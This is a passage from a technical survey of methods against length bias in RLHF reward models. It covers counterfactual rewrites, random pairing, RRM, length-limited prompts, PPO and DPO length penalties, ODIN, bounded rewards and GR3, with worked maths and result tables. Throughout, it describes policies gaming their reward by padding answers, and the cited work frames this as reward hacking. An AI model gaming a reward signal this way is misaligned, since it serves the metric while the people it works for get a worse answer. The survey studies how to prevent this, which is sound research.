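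Agreement on length barely moved, perhaps partly because people didn't agree with each other. Bharadwaj and colleagues count a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. The length comparisons scored 71.9%, the lowest of the five features, while three people choosing at random would score 75% on average. The 100 comparisons still show a fairly clear overall preference for the shorter answer, but the majority label on any one pair is close to noise, so no reward model could match it reliably. Skew is therefore the better measure of success here.

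Average accuracy on RewardBench stayed essentially the same after each fine-tuning run. A combined run with 500 rewrites each for length, jargon and vagueness lowered it by about 0.9 points. That run also reduced length skew to 45.2%, so half as many length pairs had almost the same effect, perhaps partly because of the jargon and vagueness rewrites. The method is attractive mainly because a thousand rewrites and a short fine-tuning run are cheap compared with retraining a reward model on balanced data.

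### When a rewrite changes more than length

This approach assumes that the rewriting model can change one feature without changing the others. Bharadwaj and colleagues' example for length shows how hard that is. The base answer lists three benefits of exercise in 10 words. The longer version mentions jogging, cycling and cortisol, and recommends at least 30 minutes a day. This adds information and jargon as well as words, and a reward model that prefers the longer version may be responding to any of the three.

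Rewriting also changes features of an answer unrelated to the instruction. A language model asked to lengthen an answer may also correct the spelling, smooth the grammar and replace the tone with its own. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) designed a method called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) to cancel this error by rewriting each answer twice. For length, the first rewrite makes the original answer longer and the second makes that longer version short again. RATE then compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

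Let $\tau$ be the effect of length on the reward and $e_1$ the effect of everything else that the first rewrite changed. Comparing the long rewrite $y'$ with the original $y$ gives

$$r(x,y') - r(x,y) = \tau + e_1$$

If $e_2$ is the total effect of the unintended changes still present in the second rewrite $y''$, comparing the two rewrites gives

$$r(x,y') - r(x,y'') = \tau + e_1 - e_2$$

Suppose a cleaner writing style raises the reward by 0.6 and greater length raises it by 0.2. The single rewrite makes length appear to add 0.8. If the style stays equally clean in the second rewrite, the double rewrite gives the correct 0.2.

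The method works to the extent that unintended changes survive the second rewrite. Corrected typos probably do, but an instruction to shorten the answer is likely to remove facts that were added with the extra length. Those facts are then present only in the long version, so RATE counts their effect as part of the effect of length. The second rewrite can also cause errors, for example by dropping a fact that was in the original.

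Bharadwaj and colleagues used the double rewrite for their test pairs but not for their training pairs. In training, the chosen answer was an original from the Skywork data and the rejected one was a single GPT-4o rewrite. Anything typical of GPT-4o's rewriting therefore appeared only in the rejected answers, and the reward model could have learned to penalize it. The test would not reveal this, since both answers in each test pair were GPT-4o rewrites. Applying the double rewrite to the chosen answers would remove this difference, but it would require more calls to the rewriting model and could damage some good answers.

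### The risk of teaching the opposite bias

In the length data for *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the lengthened answer lost every time. Suppose the chosen answer leads the rejected one by $q$ on quality, and lengthening the rejected answer gives it a bonus of $b$. The loss on that pair and its slope are

$$\mathcal{L}(b) = -\log\sigma(q - b), \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{db} = \sigma(b - q)$$

The slope is positive for every value of $b$, so the model can always lower its loss by reducing the bonus, even after the bonus has become a penalty. With $q = 1$, the slope falls from 0.50 at $b = 1$ to 0.27 at $b = 0$ and 0.12 at $b = -1$.

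A mirrored pair would fix this. For every pair in which the original chosen answer beats a lengthened rejected answer, the developer adds one in which a lengthened chosen answer beats the original rejected one. The combined loss is

$$-\log\sigma(q - b) - \log\sigma(q + b)$$

which is lowest at $b = 0$ whatever the value of $q$. Tie labels on pairs with equal content have the same minimum. Both designs treat padding as harmless, so a developer who thinks that padding deserves a small penalty would need more pairs of the first kind than of the second.

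After fine-tuning on the length pairs, the four models on average didn't overshoot and still preferred the longer answer more often than people did. A thousand pairs and light fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest alone, were probably too little to push a strong bias past its target. But miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both increases to overcorrection, because before fine-tuning the models' skew was about equal to people's for structure and below it for sycophancy. The intervals include zero, so this isn't certain, but it is what the slope above would predict.

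A developer should measure a reward model's length bias before applying this recipe. Some of the newer models that Fein and colleagues tested already penalised padded but correct maths answers, and labelling more long answers as worse could only strengthen that penalty. A stable RewardBench average is not enough reassurance, because it can hide lower accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better.

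### Changing quality while length stays fixed

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, avoid much of this pressure by comparing answers of roughly equal length. From a public collection of 699,000 preference pairs, they sampled 50,000 in which a clearly longer answer had won, and had GPT-4o-mini produce about 945,000 rewrites. The method makes two kinds of pair from an original pair in which a long answer $A$ beat a short answer $B$.

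The first kind keeps the content of $A$ but changes its length to match $B$, which gives $A'$. If a reward model preferred $A$ to $B$ but $B$ to $A'$, Kim and colleagues took this as a sign that $A$ had won because of its length, and they added the pair ($B$ beats $A'$) to the training data. They classed an original pair as biased if more than half of its rewrites reversed the preference this way, as was the case for 47% of pairs. The second kind keeps the length of $A$ but changes its content, which gives $A''$, and $A$ is labelled the winner. After filtering and removing duplicates, they had 412,286 training pairs.

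"Equal length" is approximate. The method sorts answers into five bins by length and counts two answers as equal if they fall into the same bin. The second-longest bin runs from 204 to 377 tokens, so one answer can be nearly twice as long as the other.

The labels are a bigger concern. For the first kind of pair, the label comes from a reward model's ranking of $B$ and $A'$, so it is only as good as that model's judgement of content. A reversal also doesn't prove length bias. If shortening removed the details that made $A$ the better answer, the model was right to rank $A$ above $B$ and $B$ above $A'$. For the second kind of pair, the method assumes that changing the content makes it worse. But one rewriting strategy, elaboration, adds examples at the same length. In an example about a singer's albums, the elaborated version names two hit songs that the original left out, and it is hard to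 see why it should lose.

Kim and colleagues checked the rewrites with a classifier that predicts whether two answers have the same meaning. However, they trained it on the rewrites themselves, labelling every rewrite meant to preserve content as equivalent and every rewrite meant to change content as different. The classifier removed at most about 1% of the rewrites. A classifier trained this way can catch a few odd cases, but not an error that most of the rewrites share.

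They tested the data on reward models built from OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model from 2023. The table compares the original reward model with the same model after full fine-tuning on the new pairs, and with ODIN, a 2024 method that gives a reward model separate outputs for quality and length. The policy rows show models trained with PPO using each reward model, compared head-to-head with Llama-2-7B-chat.

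| | Original | Counterfactual pairs | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model: RewardBench average | 48.6% | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Reward model: accuracy where people preferred a much shorter answer | 24.9% | 49.3% | 46.3% |
| Policy: mean answer length, original = 100 | 100 | 55 | 50 |
| Policy: win rate | 28.5% | 32.6% | 11.3% |
| Policy: length-controlled win rate | 19.0% | 37.2% | 12.2% |

The length bias has clearly gone. On pairs where people preferred a much shorter answer, the original model was wrong three times out of four, and the corrected one was wrong about half of the time, which is no better than chance. Accuracy also ended up near chance in all four RewardBench categories. It fell from 71.8% to 49.1% on ordinary chat, rose from 33.4% to 52.9% on safety, and ended up at 51.0% and 49.5% on the other two. Kim and colleagues describe this as more balanced performance without a loss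 in general ability. A less generous reading is that the original model relied on length and the corrected model learned nothing to replace it, at least nothing that RewardBench measures.

The policy's answers became 45% shorter and won more often, which is hard to reconcile with that reading. Brevity alone doesn't seem to explain the wins, because the ODIN policy wrote answers of similar length and won far less often. The corrected reward model must have been rewarding something useful, perhaps the factual accuracy that the second kind of pair is supposed to teach, unless the ODIN comparison is unfair. It may be, because the team had to rebuild ODIN on a smaller model than the one it was designed for. It is hard to say how much this method reduces accuracy without a test on a reward model that starts well above chance.

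The type of fine-tuning also mattered. Training the same reward model on the same pairs with LoRA left its accuracy on the short-answer pairs practically unchanged, at 24.8%. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, however, LoRA reduced length skew with only 1,000 pairs. The two teams used different models, labels and measures, so the difference has no obvious single cause, but a large dataset doesn't guarantee that light fine-tuning will work.

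Park, Jwa and colleagues built OffsetBias (2024), a set of pairs in which the worse answer has surface features that language-model judges tend to score highly, so a reward model can only get the pair right by ignoring those features. OffsetBias was one of the sources for the Skywork collection, which all four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were trained on. Those models still preferred the longer answer 60% of the time, while people preferred it 34% of the time. OffsetBias clearly didn't remove the length bias, but it may have reduced it, which only a comparison of models trained with and without OffsetBias could settle.

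Crome (Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) combines both types of change. Its causal augmentations alter a property that should affect the label, such as factual accuracy, and one answer is labeled as better. Its neutral augmentations vary mainly in properties that shouldn't matter, and the label is a tie, which avoids the one-sided pressure described above. Someone or something still has to decide which properties matter, and length is a difficult case because it sometimes carries information. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, object that methods like this, though often effective, tend to be ad hoc, with no formal guarantee that they remove a bias.

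### Borrowing answers from other prompts

A developer can avoid the errors that rewriting introduces by reusing answers already in the dataset. Singhal and colleagues tried this in 2023 with Llama-7B and called it random pairing. They paired the rejected answer to a prompt with a randomly drawn chosen answer to another prompt. They then labeled the on-topic answer as preferred, even though annotators had originally rejected it.

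Random pairing doesn't target length bias, but it affects it in two ways. First, to rank the added pairs correctly, the reward model has to check whether the answer fits the prompt, which length doesn't indicate. Second, the added pairs slightly favor shorter answers, because their winners were originally rejected and their losers originally chosen, and rejected answers tend to be shorter than chosen ones. The second effect is probably small, because answers to different prompts differ in length for many other reasons.

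| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | | | |
| Standard reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Random pairing | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80% |
| **Within-prompt correlation of length and reward** | | | |
| Standard reward model | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Random pairing | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| **Mean answer length after PPO (tokens)** | | | |
| Standard reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Random pairing | 139 | 256 | 112 |
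| **Win rate against ordinary PPO** | | | |
| Random pairing | 49% | 58% | 44% |

Of the changes to preference data that the team tested, only adding counterfactual pairs didn't lower accuracy. On WebGPT and Stack, it reduced the correlation between length and reward less than length balancing did, but on RLCD, where balancing had barely helped, it cut the correlation by about a third.

The PPO results are mixed. On WebGPT, the policy's answers were 40% shorter than with ordinary PPO and won almost as often. On Stack, the length stayed the same but the answers won 58% of comparisons, so the reward model had apparently become better at judging something other than length. On RLCD, the answers got longer and lost more often than they won. A weaker correlation between reward and length therefore doesn't guarantee shorter answers. With a correlation of 0.43, adding length may still be the easiest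 way to raise the reward.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), a different group from the Skywork team, extended the idea in *RRM* and gave a causal argument for it. They divide the reasons for a preference into contextual signals, which depend on how well the answer suits the prompt, and context-free artifacts, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. An artifact is the same whatever the prompt, so swapping prompts and answers between examples should expose it.

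Each prompt's two answers are combined with the four answers from two other random examples. If one answer in a pair belongs to the prompt and the other doesn't, the one that belongs wins. If neither belongs, the pair is a tie. Each original pair therefore yields eight new pairs with a winner and six ties.

The eight decided pairs are balanced by length automatically. The prompt's own chosen and rejected answers appear equally often as winners, and the borrowed chosen and rejected answers appear equally often as losers, so winners and losers have the same distribution of lengths over the whole dataset. The chosen answer was the longer one in about 60% of the original pairs. Adding eight pairs at 50% for each original pair lowers that share to about 51%.

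Most of the new pairs are too easy to teach a model much, so Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model, ran it on a random half of the new pairs, and kept the pairs on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Together with the 700,000 original pairs, the final data contained 2.4 million pairs. In these, the chosen answers were on average slightly shorter than the rejected ones. The filter may well have caused this, since a model biased towards length will make most of its mistakes on pairs where the irrelevant answer is longer.

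Both versions are pairwise models trained from Gemma-2-9b-it, which means they read two answers together and predict the winner instead of scoring each one separately. Each DPO policy in the table was trained on answers ranked by one of these models, and the win rates are against GPT-4.

| | Original data | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| RewardBench: hard chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
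| RewardBench: safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| RewardBench: reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| RewardBench: average | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| DPO policy: mean answer length (characters) | 2,416 | 1,723 |
| DPO policy: win rate | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| DPO policy: length-controlled win rate | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| Best of 64: mean answer length (characters) | 2,992 | 1,770 |
| Best of 64: win rate | 57.6% | 63.0% |
| Best of 64: length-controlled win rate | 40.5% | 62.8% |

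This is the strongest result for any augmentation method covered here. Answers were 29% shorter with DPO and 41% shorter with best-of-64 sampling, and they won more often even without adjusting for length. ODIN, which Liu and colleagues also tested with DPO, produced even shorter answers (1,559 characters), but its unadjusted win rate was only 37.1%. The ties contributed little, since without them the DPO policy's length-controlled win rate was 51.7% and its answers were just as short.

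The main drawback is a four-point drop in accuracy on reasoning. The team suggests that artifacts matter less in maths and code, which would explain why accuracy didn't improve but not why it fell. It may have fallen because about 70% of the training data now tested relevance, which doesn't distinguish a correct proof from a wrong one.

The labelling rule also assumes that a rejected answer is still acceptable for its prompt. That is doubtful in safety data, where the rejected answer may be harmful but the rule still ranks it above a harmless answer to another question. Accuracy on safety still rose, so the assumption doesn't seem to have done much damage.

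In principle, length bias could survive among relevant answers. The original pairs are the only ones where both answers are relevant, and they still tend to favour the longer answer, so a reward model could learn to check relevance first and then prefer the longer of two relevant answers. The large drop in the length of the selected answers suggests that this mostly didn't happen. Counterfactual rewrites would address the problem more directly, because both answers in such a pair are relevant.

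### Putting the length in the prompt

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) changes the prompt instead of the answers. It adds a maximum length and relabels the pair if the preferred answer exceeds it. In the example about leaves, adding "Answer in at most 25 words" makes the 33-word answer lose, even if an annotator had liked its friendly tone. With a limit of 50 words, both answers qualify and the annotator's choice stands. No language model has to rewrite anything, and the new label is correct by definition because the user has said how long the answer may be.

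These pairs were designed to train policies that obey length limits, and their effect on a reward model's length bias is less direct. Adding a maximum length to a prompt can turn a win for the longer answer into a win for the shorter one, but never the reverse. If the longer answer wins 60% of the original pairs and half of the added limits fall between the two lengths, it wins only 30% of the added pairs. A reward model that ignored the instructions would learn a strong preference for short answers from the added pairs. Adding minimum lengths to other prompts would offset this.

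A reward model that takes length instructions into account can learn to score answers by the limit when a prompt sets one and to favor longer answers when it doesn't. Its bias on ordinary prompts would then be as strong as before. Length instructions are therefore better suited to giving users control over length than to correcting a reward model's default preference. A developer who wants both would need to add balanced or counterfactual pairs for prompts that don't mention length.

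## Penalising length in the reward during PPO

A length penalty lowers the reward model's scores for long answers while the policy trains. Unlike changing the preference data, it doesn't require retraining or fine-tuning the reward model. At each PPO step, the policy writes a batch of answers and the reward model scores them. The training code then subtracts from each score an amount based on its answer's token count before PPO updates the policy. This takes about one extra line of code and no new data, but it is hard to choose how much to subtract.

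### Two formulas and their effect on the policy

The simplest penalty charges the same amount for every token:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $|y|$ is the length of the answer, and $\alpha$ is the price of one token in reward points. This fixed penalty is also a common baseline for post-hoc calibration. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues used a version whose price depends on how much the rewards vary:

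$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) + \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{N}\right)\sigma$$

$R$ is again the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ is a moving average of the standard deviation of rewards within a batch. The main text of their paper describes $N$ as a length that PPO should not exceed, but according to the appendix, they set it near the average length of the SFT model's answers: 50 tokens for RLCD, 100 for WebGPT and 200 for Stack.

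This formula expands to $R + \sigma - (\sigma/N)\,\mathrm{len}(y)$. Every answer gets the same bonus $\sigma$, so the bonus doesn't affect how answers compare. Each token lowers the reward by $\sigma/N$, whether it comes before or after the $N$th. The formula is therefore a fixed penalty with $\alpha = \sigma/N$, except that $\alpha$ changes with $\sigma$ during training.

The KL-regularised objective shows what either penalty does to the policy. Park and colleagues put $r - \alpha|y|$ into the exact solution in place of $r$ and obtained

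$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\, \exp\big(-\alpha|y|/\beta\big)$$

The penalty multiplies an answer's probability by $\exp(-\alpha|y|/\beta)$, which lowers it by the same proportion for every token. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.04$, the reduction is about 2.5% per token. If the reward model adds 0.001 points per token, the penalty exactly cancels this addition and leaves only the reward the answer deserves.

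The strength of the penalty therefore depends on $\beta$ as well as $\alpha$. Differentiating the average length under this solution, for one prompt, gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}|y|}{d\alpha} = -\frac{\mathrm{Var}(|y|)}{\beta}$$

If the lengths of the policy's answers have a standard deviation of 50 tokens and $\beta$ is 0.04, raising $\alpha$ by 0.0001 shortens the average answer by about 6 tokens. Tripling the KL coefficient $\beta$ without changing $\alpha$ cuts this effect to a third if the variance stays the same. These figures describe the exact solution, so they show the direction and relative size of the effect but don't predict the results of a real run.

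### Why one price does not suit every reward model

Suppose a developer subtracts 0.001 points from the reward for each character in an answer. If one answer is 600 characters longer than another, the penalty lowers its score by 0.6 points relative to the shorter one's. Whether 0.6 points is a lot depends on the range of scores the reward model gives.

The table shows how this penalty affects three made-up reward models that rank all answers identically and differ only in scale. In the medium model, each character adds 0.001 points, and the two answers differ in quality by 0.2 points. The other two multiply its scores by 0.1 and 10. Each cell shows the longer answer's score minus the shorter one's, before and after the penalty.

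| Range of scores | Longer answer is worse | Longer answer is better |
|---|---|---|
| Small (× 0.1) | +0.04 → −0.56 | +0.08 → −0.52 |
| Medium (× 1) | +0.4 → −0.2 | +0.8 → +0.2 |
| Large (× 10) | +4 → +3.4 | +8 → +7.4 |

The penalty exactly cancels the length bias in the medium model. In the small model, it outweighs the rest of the reward, so the shorter answer scores higher even when it is worse. In the large model, it removes a tenth of the bias, and the padded answer still scores well above the shorter one.

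Reward scales differ between models, although in principle the Bradley–Terry loss should fix the scale so that a gap of 1 always means a 73% chance of winning. The scale varies with how cleanly the training labels separate good answers from bad and how long the model trains on them, and some developers rescale the scores afterwards. The penalty coefficient also depends on whether length is measured in characters or tokens. An English token is roughly four characters, so a penalty of 0.001 per character is about 0.004 per token.

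Singhal and colleagues' formula solves the problem of scale. If every reward is ten times as large, so is $\sigma$, and the penalty grows in proportion. But the spread of the rewards doesn't show how much of it length accounts for. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, raised this objection: removing the correlation also requires the covariance between reward and length, which keeps changing as the policy's answers change. The price that removes a linear correlation is the slope of a regression of reward on length:

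$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,|y|)}{\mathrm{Var}(|y|)} = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_{|y|}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_{|y|}$ are the standard deviations of reward and length. This equals $\sigma/N$ only by coincidence. On WebGPT, where the within-prompt correlation was 0.72 and $N$ was 100, the two would match if lengths had a standard deviation of 72 tokens. If it were 30 tokens, the right price would be $0.024\sigma$ per token, and Singhal and colleagues' penalty would remove less than half of the bias.

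Even with the right slope, a linear length penalty corrects only a linear bias. For example, a reward model might add 1 point for the first 200 tokens of an answer and only 0.2 for the next 200, an average of 0.003 points per token. After a penalty at that rate, the first 200 tokens would still gain 0.4 points and the next 200 would lose 0.4. The policy would then tend towards 200-token answers regardless of how long an answer the question needs.

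### Attempts to restrain PPO in 2023

Singhal and colleagues tested their penalty and three other changes to PPO on the Llama-7B reward models described earlier. All four changes left the reward models themselves unchanged.

- **Reward scaling** subtracts a moving average of the reward from each score and divides by the moving standard deviation.
- **A stronger KL penalty** uses a coefficient of 0.12 instead of 0.04. Larger values kept training from converging.
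- **Omitting long outputs** replaces every answer beyond a length threshold with another answer drawn at random from the batch, so that PPO never reinforces the long ones. The threshold was 24 tokens above $N$.

"Failed" means that the reward did not rise during training.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean answer length (tokens)** | | | |
| SFT model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
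| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72 |
| Reward scaling | 128 | 249 | 82 |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Omitting long outputs | 127 | failed | failed |
| **Win rate against ordinary PPO** | | | |
| SFT model | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 44% |
| Reward scaling | 49% | 46% | 41% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 45% | 45% | 43% |
| Omitting long outputs | 48% | failed | failed |

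The length penalty worked on RLCD but failed on WebGPT and Stack. Several variants, such as a penalty that starts at a length threshold, failed in similar ways, and stricter versions generally made convergence harder. Singhal and colleagues take this as further evidence that length plays a major role in PPO. That is convincing for WebGPT, where the reward model had learned little besides length, so cancelling the reward for length left PPO little else to optimise. It is less clear why the penalty failed on Stack but not on RLCD, since length and reward were more strongly correlated on RLCD. The size of the penalty per token doesn't explain the difference either, because RLCD had the smallest $N$ and so the largest penalty per token relative to $\sigma$.

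Where training with the length penalty converged, the penalty was the most efficient of the changes. On RLCD, the length-penalised policy and the one with a stronger KL penalty both raised the average reward from 4.4 to 5.2, compared with 5.5 for ordinary PPO. The length-penalised policy used 72 tokens, while the other used 97, which was more than ordinary PPO used. Their win rates were almost the same, although judges that favour long answers probably put the shorter ones at a disadvantage.

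Every run that converged still produced longer answers than the SFT model and ended with a lower reward than ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, omitting outputs above 124 tokens still led to an average length of 127 tokens. This can happen because an omitted answer receives neither a reward nor a penalty, so nothing in the method discourages the policy from writing it.

Length also accounted for about the same share of the reward gain across these runs. Restraining PPO seems to have reduced how far the policy moved without changing its direction much. Reward scaling is a similar restraint, since dividing the reward by a constant $\sigma$ has the same optimum as multiplying the KL coefficient by $\sigma$, and Singhal and colleagues found that $\sigma$ was nearly constant. On WebGPT, the two runs had nearly the same average reward, at −0.05 and −0.06.

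### Tuning the penalty

Chen and colleagues gave the length penalty a fairer test than the single setting that failed, by replacing $\sigma/N$ with a fixed $\alpha$ and tuning it. They tried four values from 0.00005 to 0.001 per token with PPO and six from 0.000001 to 0.001 with ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm whose baseline is the reward of the policy's most likely answer. The policy and the reward model both started from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023, and they trained the reward model on about 22,000 human comparisons.

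They also changed how they judged success. A judge that likes long answers can make a longer-winded policy look better, so they trained many policies with different settings and plotted each one's quality against its average length. For quality they used a win score against the starting model, with GPT-4 as the judge and 300 open-ended prompts:

$$\text{win score} = 50 + 100 \times \frac{n_{\mathrm{win}} - n_{\mathrm{lose}}}{n}$$

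The upper edge of the plot, called the Pareto front, shows the best quality that a method achieved at each length. A correction is an improvement only if it raises this edge, rather than just moving along it to shorter answers.

By this test, a stronger KL penalty alone mostly moved results along the edge. Answers stayed short, but the policy stayed close to the starting model and its win score fell. Smaller PPO updates, from a tighter limit on how much each token's probability can change, raised the edge by about 2.5 points. Clipping the reward to a fixed range helped at some settings, but with ReMax a tight range stopped the policy from learning much. Once Chen and colleagues clipped the reward, the KL coefficient hardly mattered and the best update size was no longer clear. They found no simple rule for choosing the settings together.

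The length penalty raised the edge for both algorithms, so it does more than shorten answers. ODIN, the paper's own method, uses only the reward model's quality output during reinforcement learning, and it raised the edge further. In the largest comparison, ODIN also beat the upper edge of all the ordinary runs, with and without clipping and length penalties, at every average length from 210 tokens up (the starting model averaged 220). The penalised runs had an advantage in the direct comparison because they were tested with several values of $\alpha$ for each setting, so they had more chances to reach the edge.

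Chen and colleagues then asked eight students to compare answers from ODIN policies with answers from policies trained with a length penalty. The answers being compared had about the same average length, at roughly 220, 238 and 265 tokens. The students preferred ODIN at all three lengths, by a larger margin at the longer ones. The study was small, with 60 prompts per comparison, but its results don't depend on GPT-4's bias towards long answers.

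Their explanation is that a linear penalty can remove only a linear correlation, while ODIN also nearly eliminated the rank correlation. A penalty also subtracts the same amount for a useful token as for filler. When asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9, a penalised PPO policy correctly objected, then added a reminder about basic maths and an offer of further help, using 69 tokens. The ODIN policy objected in 18. Even at 0.001 per token, the 51 extra tokens lower the reward by only about 0.05 points, so the filler still raises the total if the reward model adds slightly more than that for politeness.

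### The length term in DPO

DPO has no separate reward to subtract from, but the penalty has an exact counterpart in its loss. Park and colleagues derived it by solving the penalised optimum above for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) + \alpha|y|$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two answers. What remains is the ordinary DPO loss with one added term:

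$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\right)\right]$$

The penalty has a plus sign because the length term accounts for part of the preference, which leaves less for the policy's probabilities to account for. At the start of ordinary DPO training, every pair has a weight of 0.5 in the gradient. With the length term, if $\alpha = 0.01$ and the two answers differ by 50 tokens, the weight is 0.38 when the chosen answer is longer and 0.62 when it is shorter. Park and colleagues describe this as a separate learning rate for each example.

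We can estimate a suitable $\alpha$ from the preference data. If the longer answer wins 60% of the time and nothing else predicts the label, the loss is lowest when the reward model scores the longer answer 0.41 higher, as calculated earlier. If all pairs differ by 50 tokens, an $\alpha$ of about 0.008 cancels this difference, and the policy learns no preference for length. A larger $\alpha$ makes the policy favour shorter answers.

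Park and colleagues tested the method in 2024 on the small model and two datasets described earlier, one of assistant dialogues and one of summaries. The length term brought the answers much closer in length to the SFT model's, though they were still slightly longer. GPT-4 judged the dialogue answers slightly better than those from ordinary DPO and the summaries slightly worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. Since GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, doing about as well with much shorter ones is a good result.

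A larger $\beta$ also shortens DPO's answers, by keeping the policy near its starting point. Policies with a small $\beta$ and the length term produced answers about as long as policies with $\beta = 0.5$ and no length term, but they had moved further from the starting model, and their win rates were nearly 20 points higher on dialogue and nearly 15 higher on summaries. Unlike a larger $\beta$, a length penalty therefore shortens answers while letting the policy change a lot in other respects. This fits the RLCD result, where the length penalty reached the same reward as a stronger KL penalty but with shorter answers.

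On the dialogue data, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of the SFT model's answers within the first tenth of an epoch, and its win rate peaked there. With the length term, the win rate rose steadily over two epochs and ended higher, with answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that relying on length had kept ordinary DPO from learning subtler features.

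One result shows that a penalty fitted to existing data may be far too small for the answers a trained policy writes, even if its $\alpha$ looks right on the preference pairs. On the answers in the dataset, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length, and a strong penalty made the correlation negative. On answers that the trained policies wrote, length explained 30–46% of the variance in the implicit reward, with or without the length term. The bias thus appeared mainly on answers unlike those in the data. PPO can at least measure the slope again on each new batch, though neither formula above includes this step.

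### Bounding the reward

If length lets the reward rise without limit, another option is to cap what the policy can gain. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways to do this. They did not include an explicit length penalty, but they retested some of the earlier remedies. Their own method passes the reward through a logistic function after subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt:

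$$r_{\mathrm{RL}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. The result is the reward model's probability that the policy's answer beats the reference, so it cannot exceed 1. Suppose an extra paragraph adds 0.1 to the raw score. When the two answers are level, this adds 0.025 to the bounded reward. When the policy's answer already leads by 4 points, it adds less than 0.002, which the KL penalty can easily outweigh. The function also shrinks the reward for real improvements in this way, because it depends only on the raw scores and not on whether length or quality raised them.

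The table shows policies trained from Gemma2-2B with one epoch of PPO. The length-controlled win rates are against the SFT model, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| | Mean length (SFT model = 100) | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100 | 50.0% |
| Ordinary PPO | 223 | 0.1% |
| Scaling by running mean and standard deviation | 354 | 0.0% |
| ODIN | 408 | 0.0% |
| Scaling to the running minimum and maximum | 129 | 67.0% |
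| Logistic function of the lead | 134 | 70.8% |

Reward scaling, which had shortened answers in 2023, failed completely here, and so did ODIN. Their win rates were near zero, which means the policies had collapsed, not just become more verbose. This setup evidently pushed PPO much harder than the earlier ones, and removing the length signal from the reward model wasn't enough. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward but raised the win rate. The bounded reward kept answers much shorter than ordinary PPO did, but they still grew by a third.

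### Rescaling the reward within a group

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, combined a bounded reward with a new kind of length penalty for GRPO. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), divides the reward by an amount that grows with length:

$$\hat{R}(x,y_i) = \frac{R(x,y_i)}{1 + \alpha\,|y_i|/\bar{\ell}}$$

$y_i$ is one of several answers that the policy generates for the same prompt, eight in the chat experiments, and $\bar{\ell}$ is their average length. Dividing by $\bar{\ell}$ makes the penalty depend on how long an answer is relative to the others for its prompt. Answers to a question that needs 1,000 tokens therefore aren't penalised ten times as much as answers to one that needs 100.

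This works only if the reward is positive. Dividing a negative score by a larger number brings it closer to zero, so a long bad answer would score higher than a short bad one. Li and colleagues avoid this in chat by first applying Fu and colleagues' logistic function, which puts every reward between 0 and 1.

Their argument against subtraction starts from how GRPO uses the rewards. It converts each one into an advantage, the distance from the group's mean in standard deviations. If the reward is $R + \lambda S$, where $S$ is a score for brevity and $\lambda$ its weight, the advantage is

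$$A = \frac{\Delta R + \lambda\,\Delta S}{\mathrm{sd}(R + \lambda S)}$$

Here $\Delta R$ and $\Delta S$ are the answer's distances from the group's average reward and average brevity score, and sd is the standard deviation within the group. If all eight answers are equally bad, $\Delta R$ is zero and the denominator is $\lambda\,\mathrm{sd}(S)$, so $\lambda$ cancels and the advantage is $\Delta S/\mathrm{sd}(S)$. The policy then trains on brevity alone, and making the penalty smaller does not weaken that signal. It can keep gaining by writing shorter bad answers, which Li and colleagues call a compensatory effect. In their comparison of the two designs, subtraction led to rapid shortening and a lower task reward at every $\lambda$ they tried.

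With multiplication, the length signal carries a weight of $R$:

$$RS - \mathrm{mean}(RS) = R\,\Delta S + \mathrm{mean}(S)\,\Delta R - \mathrm{Cov}(R,S)$$

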